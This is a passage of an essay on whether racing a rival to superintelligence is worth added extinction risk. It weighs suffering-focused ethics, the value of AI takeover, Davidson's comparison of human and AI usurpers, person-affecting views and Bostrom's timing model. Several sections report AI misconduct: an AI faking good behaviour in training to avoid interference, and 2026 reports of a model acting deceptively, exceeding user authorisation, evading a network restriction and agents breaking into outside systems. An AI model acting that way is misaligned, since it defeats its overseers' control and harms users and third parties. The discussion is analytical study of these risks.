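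The lower rows can apply if someone weighs suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness, which turns −1 into −100, or if their own side would waste most of what it could achieve. If their side reached only 1 per cent of the best possible value, and the worst possible future is as bad as the best is good, the worst future would be worth −100 even on a symmetric view. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's guess that surviving futures average less than 10 per cent of the best should therefore allow for futures worse than −10. But a future would come close to the worst possible only if a regime devoted nearly everything it controlled to producing suffering as efficiently as possible, and few rulers, even cruel ones, would want that.

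The chance of a terrible future can affect the decision to race even when it is far too small to make extinction preferable. With G at 0.95, a 0.5 per cent chance of a future worth −100 lowers R from 0.95 to about 0.45 and raises the break-even risk from 1.4 percentage points to 17. Nobody can tell a 0.5 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance in a case like this, so people who weigh suffering heavily should distrust any exact figure, including their own.

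### Suffering that happiness cannot make up for

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. The mildest versions give suffering more weight than happiness, as in the lower rows of the table. Stricter versions hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. Negative utilitarians go further and say that only suffering counts. On their view, an empty universe scores 0 and any universe that contains suffering scores less, so the claim that extinction would destroy nearly all future value is false. They would compare governments by how much suffering each would cause.

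A less extreme position counts goods and bads separately. Earlier, a view that capped both totals made a small amount of misery important, but the total could never fall below −1. Some people would cap only the goods. They might think that another trillion happy lives add little to a universe that already has plenty, but that each extra life of torment is as bad as the last. A simple formula for this view is

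value = 1 − e^(−W/k) − M/k

where M is the number of lives as bad as the others are good, and W and k mean the same as in the earlier bounded formula. The table uses a k of 10¹² and shows how the value changes as a civilization grows and the ratio of miserable to good lives stays the same.

| Good lives | 1 miserable life per 100 good ones | 1 per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹² | 0.62 | 0.63 |
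| 10¹³ | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10¹⁶ | −99 | 0 |
| 10¹⁸ | −9,999 | −99 |

Size no longer cancels out in comparisons between governments. At 10¹⁴ good lives, a government that allowed one miserable life per 10,000 good ones would achieve almost all the possible value, and one that allowed one per 100 would achieve none, so R would be 0 and the break-even risk 34 points. At 10¹⁸ good lives, both futures are far worse than extinction. On this view, extinction can lose a value of at most 1 but a large civilization can do unlimited harm, so Bostrom's vast numbers of possible lives are a reason to fear expansion unless almost nobody suffers.

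If 10²⁰ people lived wonderful lives and one in ten million was miserable, the formula would give that world a value of −9, so nobody should want it to exist. Most people would find this hard to accept. But capping bads also has a repugnant implication. With a k of 10¹², once 10¹⁴ people are in torment, adding another 10¹⁴ makes almost no difference. A defender of uncapped bads can fairly say that the second group's pain is as real as the first's, and that the happiness of strangers does not help either group. People who find both implications unacceptable may want to cap neither total, but then they must accept linear value and its strange gambles.

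### Whether the danger favours a race

A small chance of terrible suffering under a rival seems to justify accepting a lot of extra risk to beat that rival, but a democratic lead would not rule out such suffering. Delaney conceded that America might not stay a democracy. One reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* expects that by default it would not if it won the race to superintelligence, because a chief executive or a board would control the AI systems. Harris and her co-authors agree that the United States bears substantial responsibility for atrocities such as the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, which its intelligence agencies encouraged and supported.

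An AI takeover might also cause suffering. Harris and her co-authors suggest that an AI system trained to please a religious fanatic might build a hell to make his scriptures come true, without anyone asking it to. Only an extinction that leaves no minds behind would rule out such suffering.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on which outcomes could lead to a future worse than extinction. It starts from the usual example, with R at 0.95, and gives different outcomes a 0.5% chance of turning into a future worth −100.

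| Outcomes with a half per cent chance of −100 | Break-even risk (points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 |
| The rival's future only | 17 |
| The rival's future, and one's own with half that chance | 12 |
| The rival's future and AI takeover | 11 |
| The rival's future and one's own | 2.8 |
| All of them | 1.4 |

If every outcome has the same chance of ending terribly, the break-even risk does not change, because an equal chance gives no reason to prefer one outcome over another. Suffering risks therefore favour a race only to the extent that the rival is more likely to cause them than one's own side and AI systems are. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is the most likely cause should accept even less added risk than the first row allows.

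If q were 2 per cent for both governments and zero for catastrophe, each human-led future would be worth about −1, and extinction would look better than either. Treating this as a reason to bring about extinction would be a serious mistake. The 2 per cent is a guess, the weight of 100 is one moral view among many, and billions of people want to live. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity. Harris and her co-authors, who worry greatly about suffering, point out that prominent negative utilitarians emphasise cooperation and compromise. Anyone who accepts these numbers can do far more good by making the worst futures less likely under any leadership than by causing extinction.

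A race could make those futures more likely. War and hostility between great powers raise the risk that threats are carried out. Harris and her co-authors warn that trying to strip fanatics of all power, whatever the consequences, would also risk conflict. They recommend preventing coups that use AI, protecting democracy and making AI systems that resist fanaticism. They also support export controls on AI chips, which would slow rivals without requiring American companies to take less care.

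## Whether a future run by misaligned AI is worth nothing

Most of the calculations so far have valued AI takeover at 0, the same as extinction. But AI systems that took over might spare people, have good lives of their own, or build something that people would admire. Let c be the value of a takeover, and let B₁ and B₂ be the average value of a future that escapes catastrophe, without and with racing. The break-even risk is then

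(1 − p) × (B₂ − B₁) / (B₂ − c)

Only the takeovers that a race adds count towards c, because those that would have happened anyway are equally bad in both cases and cancel out. The table gives the break-even risk in percentage points for the usual example.

| R | c = −0.5 | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
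| 0.1 | 18 | 30 | 34 | 47 | 76 |

Someone who puts R at 0.95 can almost ignore c, because they should accept less than 3 points of added risk even if a takeover kept half the value of the future. At R = 0.1, raising c from 0 to 0.5 raises the break-even risk from 30 points to 76, because a takeover would then be five times as good as the rival's victory. The value of AI-run futures therefore matters most to people who think a rival's victory would be very bad.

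### What a takeover would leave behind

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes three things people could lose. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. (Power over others can be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach decides how the players train, and they agree to it and benefit.) Under incapacitation, people can no longer make good lives for themselves, for example by finding food and shelter or forming friendships. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over where civilization goes.

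People could suffer some of these losses without the others. Humans decide the future of giant pandas, but a panda in a good reserve eats well and raises its young. If AI systems kept humans in the same way, the humans would be dominated and disenfranchised but not incapacitated. The AI systems would give up almost nothing by leaving humans one star, so a very slight concern for people might be enough to make them do it, as it might be for a selfish dictator. Bales warns that relying on this is dangerous, because people who care whether humanity survives make many of today's decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that protection.

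The table compares four kinds of takeover on a scale where 0 is an empty universe and 1 is a future led by one's own side. It leaves out the deaths of people now alive, which would be terrible on almost any view.

| What the takeover leaves | Linear value | Low ceiling on value | Human self-government matters most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No people, and machines that feel nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
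| People living in comfort, and machines that feel nothing | almost 0 | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| No people, and machines whose lives happen to be good | anywhere from almost 0 to close to 1 | close to 1 | 0 |
| No people, and machines that share some human aims | depends on which aims are missing | close to 1 | 0 |

The human reserve in the second row is hard to tell apart from the comfortable dictatorship that Delaney expects from the Chinese Communist Party. Life might be much the same in both for everyone except the ruler. Anyone who values the dictatorship at 0.1 and the reserve at 0 needs a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that a human ruler, or his heirs, might eventually change course.

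It also matters who loses control. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing control. If R and c are both 0.1, no value is lost when an AI takeover replaces the rival's regime, but 0.9 is lost when it replaces a future led by one's own side.

### Whether the AI systems' own lives would count

Yudkowsky would put c very close to 0, because he thinks even small errors in an AI's values would probably remove nearly everything worthwhile. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees and compares AI systems to human descendants. Our distant descendants will probably have values we would dislike, much as our ancestors would have disliked ours, and most people don't think this makes the future worthless. Like them, AI systems would come out of our civilization and inherit much of its culture.

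Comparing misaligned AI with future humans whose values have drifted is useful for anyone who assumes that human values will stay as they are. But shared biology will probably keep future people's values closer to ours than an AI's would be. If human values did drift as far as an AI's, that might only show that the human-led future was also worth less than it seemed.

Christiano's *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* separates two questions that people often confuse, according to the summary in *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*. One is whether an AI can suffer in ways that people should care about, and the other is whether people should be happy for it to inherit the universe. A mind can deserve kindness without being a good successor. People who welcome AI successors often think of them as children, but Christiano considers corporations an equally accurate comparison.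 In a passage quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through space and maximising something like profit.

He still thinks that some AI systems with no human values built into them could be good successors. In his thought experiment, people simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilization, then hand it control of the real world. The argument for the handover is a version of the golden rule, since people in a simulation would want their simulators to do the same for them. The systems that companies are building didn't arise in this way, so the thought experiment is little help in judging whether they would be good successors.

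Matthew Barnett defends AI-run futures at greater length in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He argues from total utilitarianism, which counts the welfare of all beings equally. A civilization of conscious machines might enjoy pursuing an odd goal such as making paperclips, and Barnett sees no great moral difference between that and a person's wish for a luxury watch.

He doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. He also expects even misaligned systems to have picked up many human ideas about what is valuable, since companies train AI largely on human writing.

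Human-led futures might also do little to increase happiness. Few people are total utilitarians, and people usually create conscious beings in order to use them, as farmers do with animals. Barnett expects people who controlled advanced AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves. Whether their machines were conscious would then depend on whether conscious machines did the work more cheaply, as it would in a future run by AI systems.

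The weak point in this argument is that a small group can add a lot of value if its members deliberately aim at it. Suppose that a human-led future devotes 1 per cent of its resources to creating the best possible lives, that an AI-run future devotes none, and that all other resources in both futures produce good experiences only by accident. If deliberate use produces a thousand times as much value per unit of resources, the AI-run future is worth 9 per cent of the human-led one. If it produces only three times as much, the AI-run future is worth 98 per cent. Nobody knows which multiple is closer to the truth, and the accidental experiences could just as easily be bad, if pain made machines work better.

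*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that favouring human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. Barnett compares AI systems to people whose values he strongly dislikes but whose rights he still respects. That is a good reason to treat AI systems decently, but not to expect much good from whatever they do with the galaxies. Many people also want humanity itself to continue, and for them no AI civilization could fully replace it. Barnett rejects this view as discrimination by species. It might be more like the partiality of wanting one's family or language to survive, which is hardly shameful.

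If AI systems can have good or bad lives, human control also has a moral downside. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that AI development has to avoid both creating misaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral concern. A human-led future that kept billions of conscious minds as tools might not be worth much more than an AI-run one.

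### Comparing those who would seize power

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a world ruled by AI systems with one in which one person or a small group has used AI to take over. He calls the piece a rough research note and leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse.

Davidson first compares ordinary people with current AI models. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody notices. AI companies can choose what to reward, watch their models constantly and sometimes read their reasoning. They also train their models heavily to be kind and honest. He therefore expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the average person.

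But average AI systems and average people don't seize the world. Davidson compares only those that would, and he draws two bell curves to show why this matters. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose people's moral quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems' has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The AI systems' standard deviation is larger because nobody knows much about what they will want. Suppose also that any person or AI system scoring below −1 would seize power if they could.

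About 16 per cent of people and 25 per cent of AI systems fall below the threshold. The people below it score −1.5 on average, and the AI systems −2.8. AI systems are better on average, but the ones that would seize power are much worse than the people who would, entirely because AI scores are more spread out. If both groups had a standard deviation of 1, the AI systems below the threshold would average −1.4, slightly better than the people. They average worse than the people once the standard deviation for AI systems exceeds about 1.25.

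Davidson then gives a reason to think that selection is weaker for AI. Whether a mind seizes power depends less on its long-term aims than on whether it respects the law, other people's property and their freedom to decide for themselves, because almost any mind that cared only about outcomes would want to be in charge. An AI takeover would therefore mostly be evidence that training had failed to make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and control. Training might have done better at giving it good aims, because some obstacles to corrigibility may not apply there.

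The same model can include this by treating willingness to seize power as a separate trait. If a quarter of AI systems have enough of it to seize power, and its correlation with bad values is only 0.5, the systems that seize power average −0.9. They average better than the human usurpers whenever the correlation is below about two thirds.

| Assumptions | People who would seize power | AI systems that would seize power |
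| --- | --- | --- |
| The original curves | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| AI systems' standard deviation is 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| People's standard deviation is 2 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Seizing power is only half correlated with bad values in AI | −1.5 | −0.9 |

The third row reflects Davidson's worry that people vary enormously and that those who seize power are unusually likely to be narcissistic, ruthless and manipulative. But he adds that such people often behave badly to get ahead, so they might behave better once they have everything they want.

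A single score also doesn't distinguish waste from cruelty. Davidson thinks a human ruler is more likely than an AI to hurt people out of revenge or sadism. If 19 out of 20 human usurpers would create a future worth 0.3 and the other one a future worth −10, their average would be about −0.2, which is worse than the 0 from an AI that wasted everything. He also gives great weight to the idea that an AI able to take over would be too intelligent to make disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats, though a human ruler could avoid many of these by taking an AI's advice.

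### Replies from people who expect alignment to be hard

Davidson's note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, was also posted on the forum LessWrong, where it drew a long discussion. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who fears that AI could kill everyone, thought its argument was right if alignment turns out to be easy but wrong if it is hard. He expected alignment to get harder as companies relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving results. Davidson asked whether this made AI takeover worse or only more likely. Hubinger answered that it did both, because the AI's values are likely to be worse if alignment is harder.

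Another commenter went further, arguing that an AI intelligent enough to take over would behave well in training whatever it wanted, because doing so would earn it high reward and keep its developers from interfering. Good behaviour in training would then be no evidence of its aims. This is the most serious objection to Davidson's starting point, because he infers the average AI's values from how companies train it. Accepting the objection would lower the mean and increase the spread in the bell-curve model.

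Davidson doesn't expect AI to want anything truly alien, because he thinks humans and AI systems divide the world into similar concepts. A critic replied that neural networks often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended, as in the well-known case of a model that was meant to identify tumours but identified rulers instead. Another commenter pointed out that people can still understand these unintended goals, so the evidence only partly contradicts Davidson. The critic conceded this and said it was only a hunch that goals would become harder to understand as systems grew more complex.

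The same critic argued that AI systems are much more likely than people to cause extinction, since almost no competent person wants that. Someone replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, they said, but he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced everyone with machines he preferred. The critic thought even this would be very different from extinction, because the survivors might one day build something better. How much this possibility is worth depends on how permanent the regime is.

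One commenter thought that dictators rarely care what happens far away, so most of the universe could turn out well even if the places near the ruler were terrible. Another replied that many people have ugly opinions about how everyone should live, and that a ruler bent on survival would want every star's energy for himself. Unlimited wants like these lower R as much as they lower the value of a usurper's future.

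According to another comment, people deciding how much care to take should compare worlds where alignment barely succeeds with worlds where it barely fails, and AI systems that were nearly aligned are more likely to keep some human values. If the extra takeovers caused by racing were near misses like these, c would be higher for them than for the average takeover. But this depends on how people race, since skipping months of safety testing could turn an easy success into a complete failure.

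### How models behaved in 2026

Davidson wrote that the models of early 2025 were humble, cooperative and kind. One LessWrong commenter guessed from experiments in simulated games that Claude, Anthropic's model, was probably more altruistic and cooperative than the median Western person, and that most other models were about the same or a bit worse. The commenter noted that the models had nothing to gain or lose in those games.

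*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay that expects alignment to be hard, accepts that the niceness of such models is some evidence about them, but argues that the reasons for reassurance apply less as training methods change. Davidson had the same worry. He expected future models to learn mostly by completing tasks in automated environments, which would reward drives such as using resources well and finishing on time, and might produce systems that wasted most of the future.

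OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits that worry. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes acted beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at persisting until a task was finished, but that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits.

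Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours before the company stopped it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents had also broken into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing websites more than 50 times.

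Most people don't break into health insurance systems to finish a piece of work, so these reports make it harder to say that AI systems are more honest and restrained than people. But they are much weaker evidence of what the systems would do with unlimited power. The agents seem to have been trying to complete tasks, not to hurt anyone or enrich themselves, and nobody has put human workers through the same tests. Companies and journalists also report failures but not the far larger number of uneventful sessions. The Astra case gives Davidson's side some support, since OpenAI found the problem before release and plans to use training that rewards the right behaviour.

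In the bell-curve model, bad behaviour in current AI systems is a reason to raise p, the chance of takeover, more than to lower the value of a future after takeover. If AI systems' mean score falls from 1 to 0 and the standard deviation stays at 3, the share that would seize power rises from 25 to 37 per cent, but the average score of that share falls only from −2.8 to −3.1.

### A usurper is not a ruling party

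The human in Davidson's comparison has decided to take over the world. A Chinese lead would usually give more power to an existing government, most of whose officials got their positions through ordinary careers. If such rulers come from the worse half of people, and usurpers from the worst 16 per cent, the rulers would average −0.8 on the earlier scale instead of −1.5, and would compare better with the AI systems. The rulers would also have to deal with one another, unless one of them used AI to do without the rest.

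So Davidson's argument lowers R only if a usurper is more likely under the rival's government than under one's own. Suppose that, without a usurper, the rival's future would be worth 0.8 and one's own 1, and that any usurper's future would be worth 0.1. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of falling to a usurper, R stays at about 0.8. If the rival's chance is 40 per cent and one's own is still 20, R falls to 0.63. Chinese leaders face fewer obstacles to taking all the power, but American companies are building the most capable systems, and somebody inside one of them or in the White House could also try to take it. One LessWrong commenter wasn't confident that control of the world by the US government would be good even without a usurper.

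Stealing a model is closer to Davidson's case. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies might hold back a dangerous model but fail to protect it. Whoever stole it would have been willing and able to break into a large company or the US government, so theft would select people much as usurpation does. The commenter expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover, and concluded that companies should do more to secure their models. Better security would reduce the risk from both thieves and AI systems, so the case for it doesn't depend on which would rule worse.

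## Moral views that give less weight to the far future

Most of the value in these comparisons belongs to people who don't exist yet, but many people don't think never being born is a loss to anyone. On that view, the harm of extinction is the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive, so the difference in badness between extinction and a rival's victory might be much smaller.

### Making people happy and making happy people

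On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson 1967) is an early defence of this idea. Critics had said that utilitarians must want people to have as many happy children as possible. Narveson replied with a story in which the king of Fervia announces that the general happiness will rise because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thinks there is the same mistake in the argument for having a happy child. Nobody else gains directly, and the child is not happier than before, because he did not exist.

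He treated misery differently. He thought a couple have a duty not to have a child if they can predict that he would suffer from a painful disease all his life. Narveson explained that people can break a duty only if they fail somebody. A couple who have a miserable child fail him, but a couple who have no child fail nobody. Philosophers call this difference between happy and miserable lives the asymmetry. Decades later, Narveson wrote that utilitarianism requires "making people happy" but does not require creating happy people.

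Under the asymmetry, miserable lives count against the far future, but happy lives don't count in its favour. If a trillion people live after us and one in a hundred has a life as bad as an average life today is good, those 10 billion miserable lives would outweigh the loss of all 8 billion people now alive. Extinction would then be the better outcome, although 99 per cent of those future people would be glad to exist. One way to avoid this awkward conclusion is to let happy lives cancel out miserable ones but add nothing beyond that. A far future that is good on balance then counts for nothing.

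### Why later people could not complain

A rival's victory would also change who is born. If a couple conceive a month later, they have a different child, because a different egg and sperm meet. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. A Chinese victory would change where people work, whom they marry and when they have children, so after a few generations probably nobody alive would have been born without it.

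Suppose that people 200 years into a permanent dictatorship are poorer and less free than people in a democracy would have been, but still have lives worth living. The regime has not made their lives worse, because without it they would not have existed. This is the non-identity problem. On a strict person-affecting view, it means that the regime harms almost nobody except the people alive when it begins.

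Most philosophers take such results as a sign of a mistake. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Kavka's case of a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave for $50,000. The child's life is worth living, and the child would never have existed without the contract, but almost everyone thinks the couple do something terrible. A dictator who designed contented servants would do the same thing on a larger scale.

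A few philosophers, including David Heyd and David Boonin, accept that nobody does wrong in at least some of these cases. Boonin thinks ordinary life misleads people, because there a low quality of life usually means somebody has been made worse off. Others give up the person-affecting view and add up everyone's wellbeing, whoever they turn out to be. That brings back the astronomical numbers, along with what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes.

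A compromise is to compare people one for one. On this view, a couple who will have a child anyway should have the child who would be better off, but nobody has to create extra people. For governments, this could make the choice between them matter more than extinction, because extinction would count only as a loss to people now alive. Suppose that a trillion people will live for 80 years each under either government and that a dictatorship would reduce their wellbeing by a fifth. The loss would equal 16 trillion years of good life, which is 50 times what the people now alive would lose if they all died.

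But these judgments are hard to fit together. If an empty future is exactly as good as both a democratic one and an authoritarian one, those two futures should be equally good, but under the compromise they aren't. John Broome has argued against the underlying claim that adding people within some range of wellbeing leaves a future exactly as good. Someone could reply that an empty future can't be ranked against an inhabited one, but then there is no common scale for calculating a break-even risk.

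### Counting only people now alive

The strict view at least allows a simple calculation. If extinction kills 8 billion people who each had 40 years left, the loss is 320 billion life-years. If a rival's victory puts 6 billion people under dictators for the first time and reduces their wellbeing by a fifth for the rest of their lives, the loss is equivalent to 6 billion × 40 × 0.2 = 48 billion life-years, or 15 per cent of the loss from extinction. R is therefore 0.85, and the break-even risk in the usual example is 4.2 percentage points.

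The fifth is a guess, which surveys of life satisfaction can only roughly check. The table varies it and keeps everything else the same.

| Wellbeing each newly ruled person loses | Equivalent life-years lost | Share of the loss from extinction | R | Break-even risk (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12 billion | 4% | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 48 billion | 15% | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 40% | 96 billion | 30% | 0.70 | 8.6 |
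| 100% | 240 billion | 75% | 0.25 | 24 |
| 150% | 360 billion | 113% | −0.13 | 39 |

If the regime took away 100 per cent of the value of its new subjects' lives, they would be no better off than dead. To do as much harm as extinction, it would have to take away 133 per cent, making their lives a third as bad as they are now good. A regime like North Korea's might do that to many people, but it is hard to imagine one doing it to nearly everyone on Earth.

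The 6 billion figure is probably too high, because many people outside China already live under authoritarian governments. If the true figure is 3 billion, the loss falls to 7.5 per cent. But a democratic lead might free people who live under dictators now. If dictatorship also lowered the wellbeing of the other 2 billion people by a fifth, and a democratic victory ended it, R would be 0.8 and the break-even risk would be 5.6 points.

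If everyone lives longer and the regime lasts, the loss from dictatorship is still 15 per cent of the loss from extinction. With a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years, extinction would cause a loss of 11.2 trillion life-years and dictatorship a loss of 1.68 trillion. But few regimes would last that long. If the regime had a 10 per cent chance of falling each century, people would spend only about 42 per cent of their remaining years under it. The loss from dictatorship would then fall to 6 per cent of the loss from extinction, and the break-even risk to 1.7 points. So even on a view that ignores the unborn, it would matter whether a dictator could make his rule permanent.

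### If superintelligence could end ageing

The 1,400 years come from Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people who already exist. Its conclusion is almost the opposite of the one Bostrom reached in 2003, when he counted everyone who might ever live and put safety far ahead of speed.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it cured ageing, they might face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now would then raise life expectancy if

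(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent compares launching now with never launching. Waiting can be better than either, because safety research may reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

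(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ is the chance afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives about 10 per cent. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, people should wait about three years.

This calculation exaggerates the harm of a short wait. The model assumes that everyone faces the same constant risk of death, so an average of 40 years left means a yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8 per cent of humanity a year. With that figure, the formula implies that people should launch at about 3 per cent and wait about eight years.

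In Bostrom's further models, people who care less about distant years should usually wait longer to launch, unless they expect life after the launch to be much better. So should people who would refuse a coin toss between dying and living much longer. The old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Overall, Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists, then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less cooperative states or by requiring controls that push the world towards totalitarianism.

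He doesn't consider which country leads, but his numbers can be combined with the earlier ones. If a Chinese-led project cured ageing for everyone but reduced the wellbeing of 6 billion people by a fifth, people now alive would still get about 30 times as many good years as they would if nobody ever built superintelligence. On this view, a permanent halt is much worse than losing to China. Getting the cure sooner is also worth some risk. If the race brought it forward by a year, the break-even risk would rise from 4.2 points to 4.8, and five years would raise it to 7.5.

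Politics would matter much more if the rival kept the cure from its new subjects. If those subjects lived for 40 years at four-fifths of their wellbeing while everyone else lived for 1,400 years, R would be 0.27 and the break-even risk would be 23 points. A ruler might have little reason to withhold the treatment if it were cheap, but he could still use it to reward loyalty.

Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would use it to argue for acceleration anyway, although it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible mixture of views. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. He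 is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he disagrees that acceleration would be good even for people like him.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. This is more worrying when rulers are old, and President Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. A ruler of 80 with eight years left would live longer on average by launching AGI at any risk below 99.4 per cent.

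### Freedom that welfare cannot replace

Many people think that everyone has rights to speak, worship and choose their rulers, and that no amount of comfort makes up for losing them. On this view, counting dictatorship as a one-fifth loss of wellbeing, much like a chronic illness, misses what is wrong with it. The philosopher John Rawls held that, in reasonably prosperous societies, basic liberties take priority over gains in wealth.

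Philip Pettit, another philosopher, defends the idea of freedom as non-domination, in which a person is free only if nobody has arbitrary power over him. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. By this standard, the comfortable dictatorship that Delaney expects from the Communist Party would make all its subjects unfree, and so would an AI that kept people in a pleasant reserve.

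It is less clear what these views imply about extinction. Someone who wanted only to minimize domination would have to welcome extinction, since it would end all domination. It makes more sense to value free lives and to give 0 to any future without them. R is then 0, and the best policy gives the highest chance of a free future, (1 − p) × w. This is Kavka's rule of trying to avoid every disaster. In the usual example, the break-even risk is 34 points.

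But most people in dictatorships don't regard their lives as worthless. They marry, have friends and want their children to live. Dissidents and refugees accept a serious risk of death for freedom, but they choose that risk for themselves.

A freedom-based view also doesn't automatically favour an American victory. If the United States gained uncontested power over the world, people in Indonesia or Nigeria would depend on a government they couldn't vote out. They might expect better treatment than from China, but on Pettit's view a slave with a kind master is still unfree. If w is the chance that everyone is free, a race to put one country in charge of the rest may not raise w much. Someone who cares most about self-government has a stronger reason to want several powers that can check one another, even though this brings risks of threats and war.

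### Gambling with other nations' lives

Many defenders of rights treat them as limits on what anyone may do, rather than as something to maximise. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one patient to save five others. Applied to a race, this view implies that no state may gamble with the lives of people in other countries who have had no say. Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If an American race added 4 percentage points to the risk of extinction, expected deaths would rise by 320 million, more than 300 million of them outside the United States.

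An absolute ban on imposing risk would be impossible to follow, since every flight puts people on the ground in slight danger. People accept such risks when they are small and nearly everyone benefits from the practice. A 4-point risk of killing everyone isn't small, but defenders of racing could say that foreigners benefit too. That depends on where they live. Someone whom the rival would newly rule, at a cost of a fifth of his wellbeing, would gain on average from any race that added less than 5.6 points to the risk. Someone who would live under a dictator whoever won gains nothing and bears the whole risk. A race that added 4 points would therefore raise expected wellbeing for 6 billion people and lower it for 2 billion.

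The average doesn't show that disagreement, so someone who believes in rights may reject it. Hypothetical consent is also a poor substitute for asking people. Governments that think racing serves the whole world could seek other countries' agreement, but few have tried.

The strongest reply is that the United States might not protect anyone by stopping alone. If China's project went ahead with less care, foreigners would face the same gamble, run by a different government. But this supports an agreement that binds both countries, since the Chinese government has no more right than the American one to risk everybody's lives.

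### What is wrong with extinction, if not the unborn

*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen) notes that many people think extinction would be a tragedy but agree less about why. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) lists four possible reasons why it would be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. Finneron-Burns judges these reasons from a contractualist perspective, on which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principle allowing it. She accepts only the last two, because people who will never exist cannot object to anything. Her view therefore emphasises how extinction happens. It would be terribly wrong for an AI to kill everyone, but there might be nothing wrong with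 people voluntarily ceasing to have children if this caused no distress.

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) puts more weight on the second and fourth reasons. He imagines that everyone now alive lives a normal life but no more children are born. He thinks most people would be horrified, and much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless. He concludes that the meaning of people's lives now depends on others coming after them. Under a permanent dictatorship, others would still come after them, so on this view it would usually be much better than extinction. The exceptions are people whose work depends on something the regime would destroy. A Uyghur poet might find little comfort in the survival of humanity if nobody would read his language.

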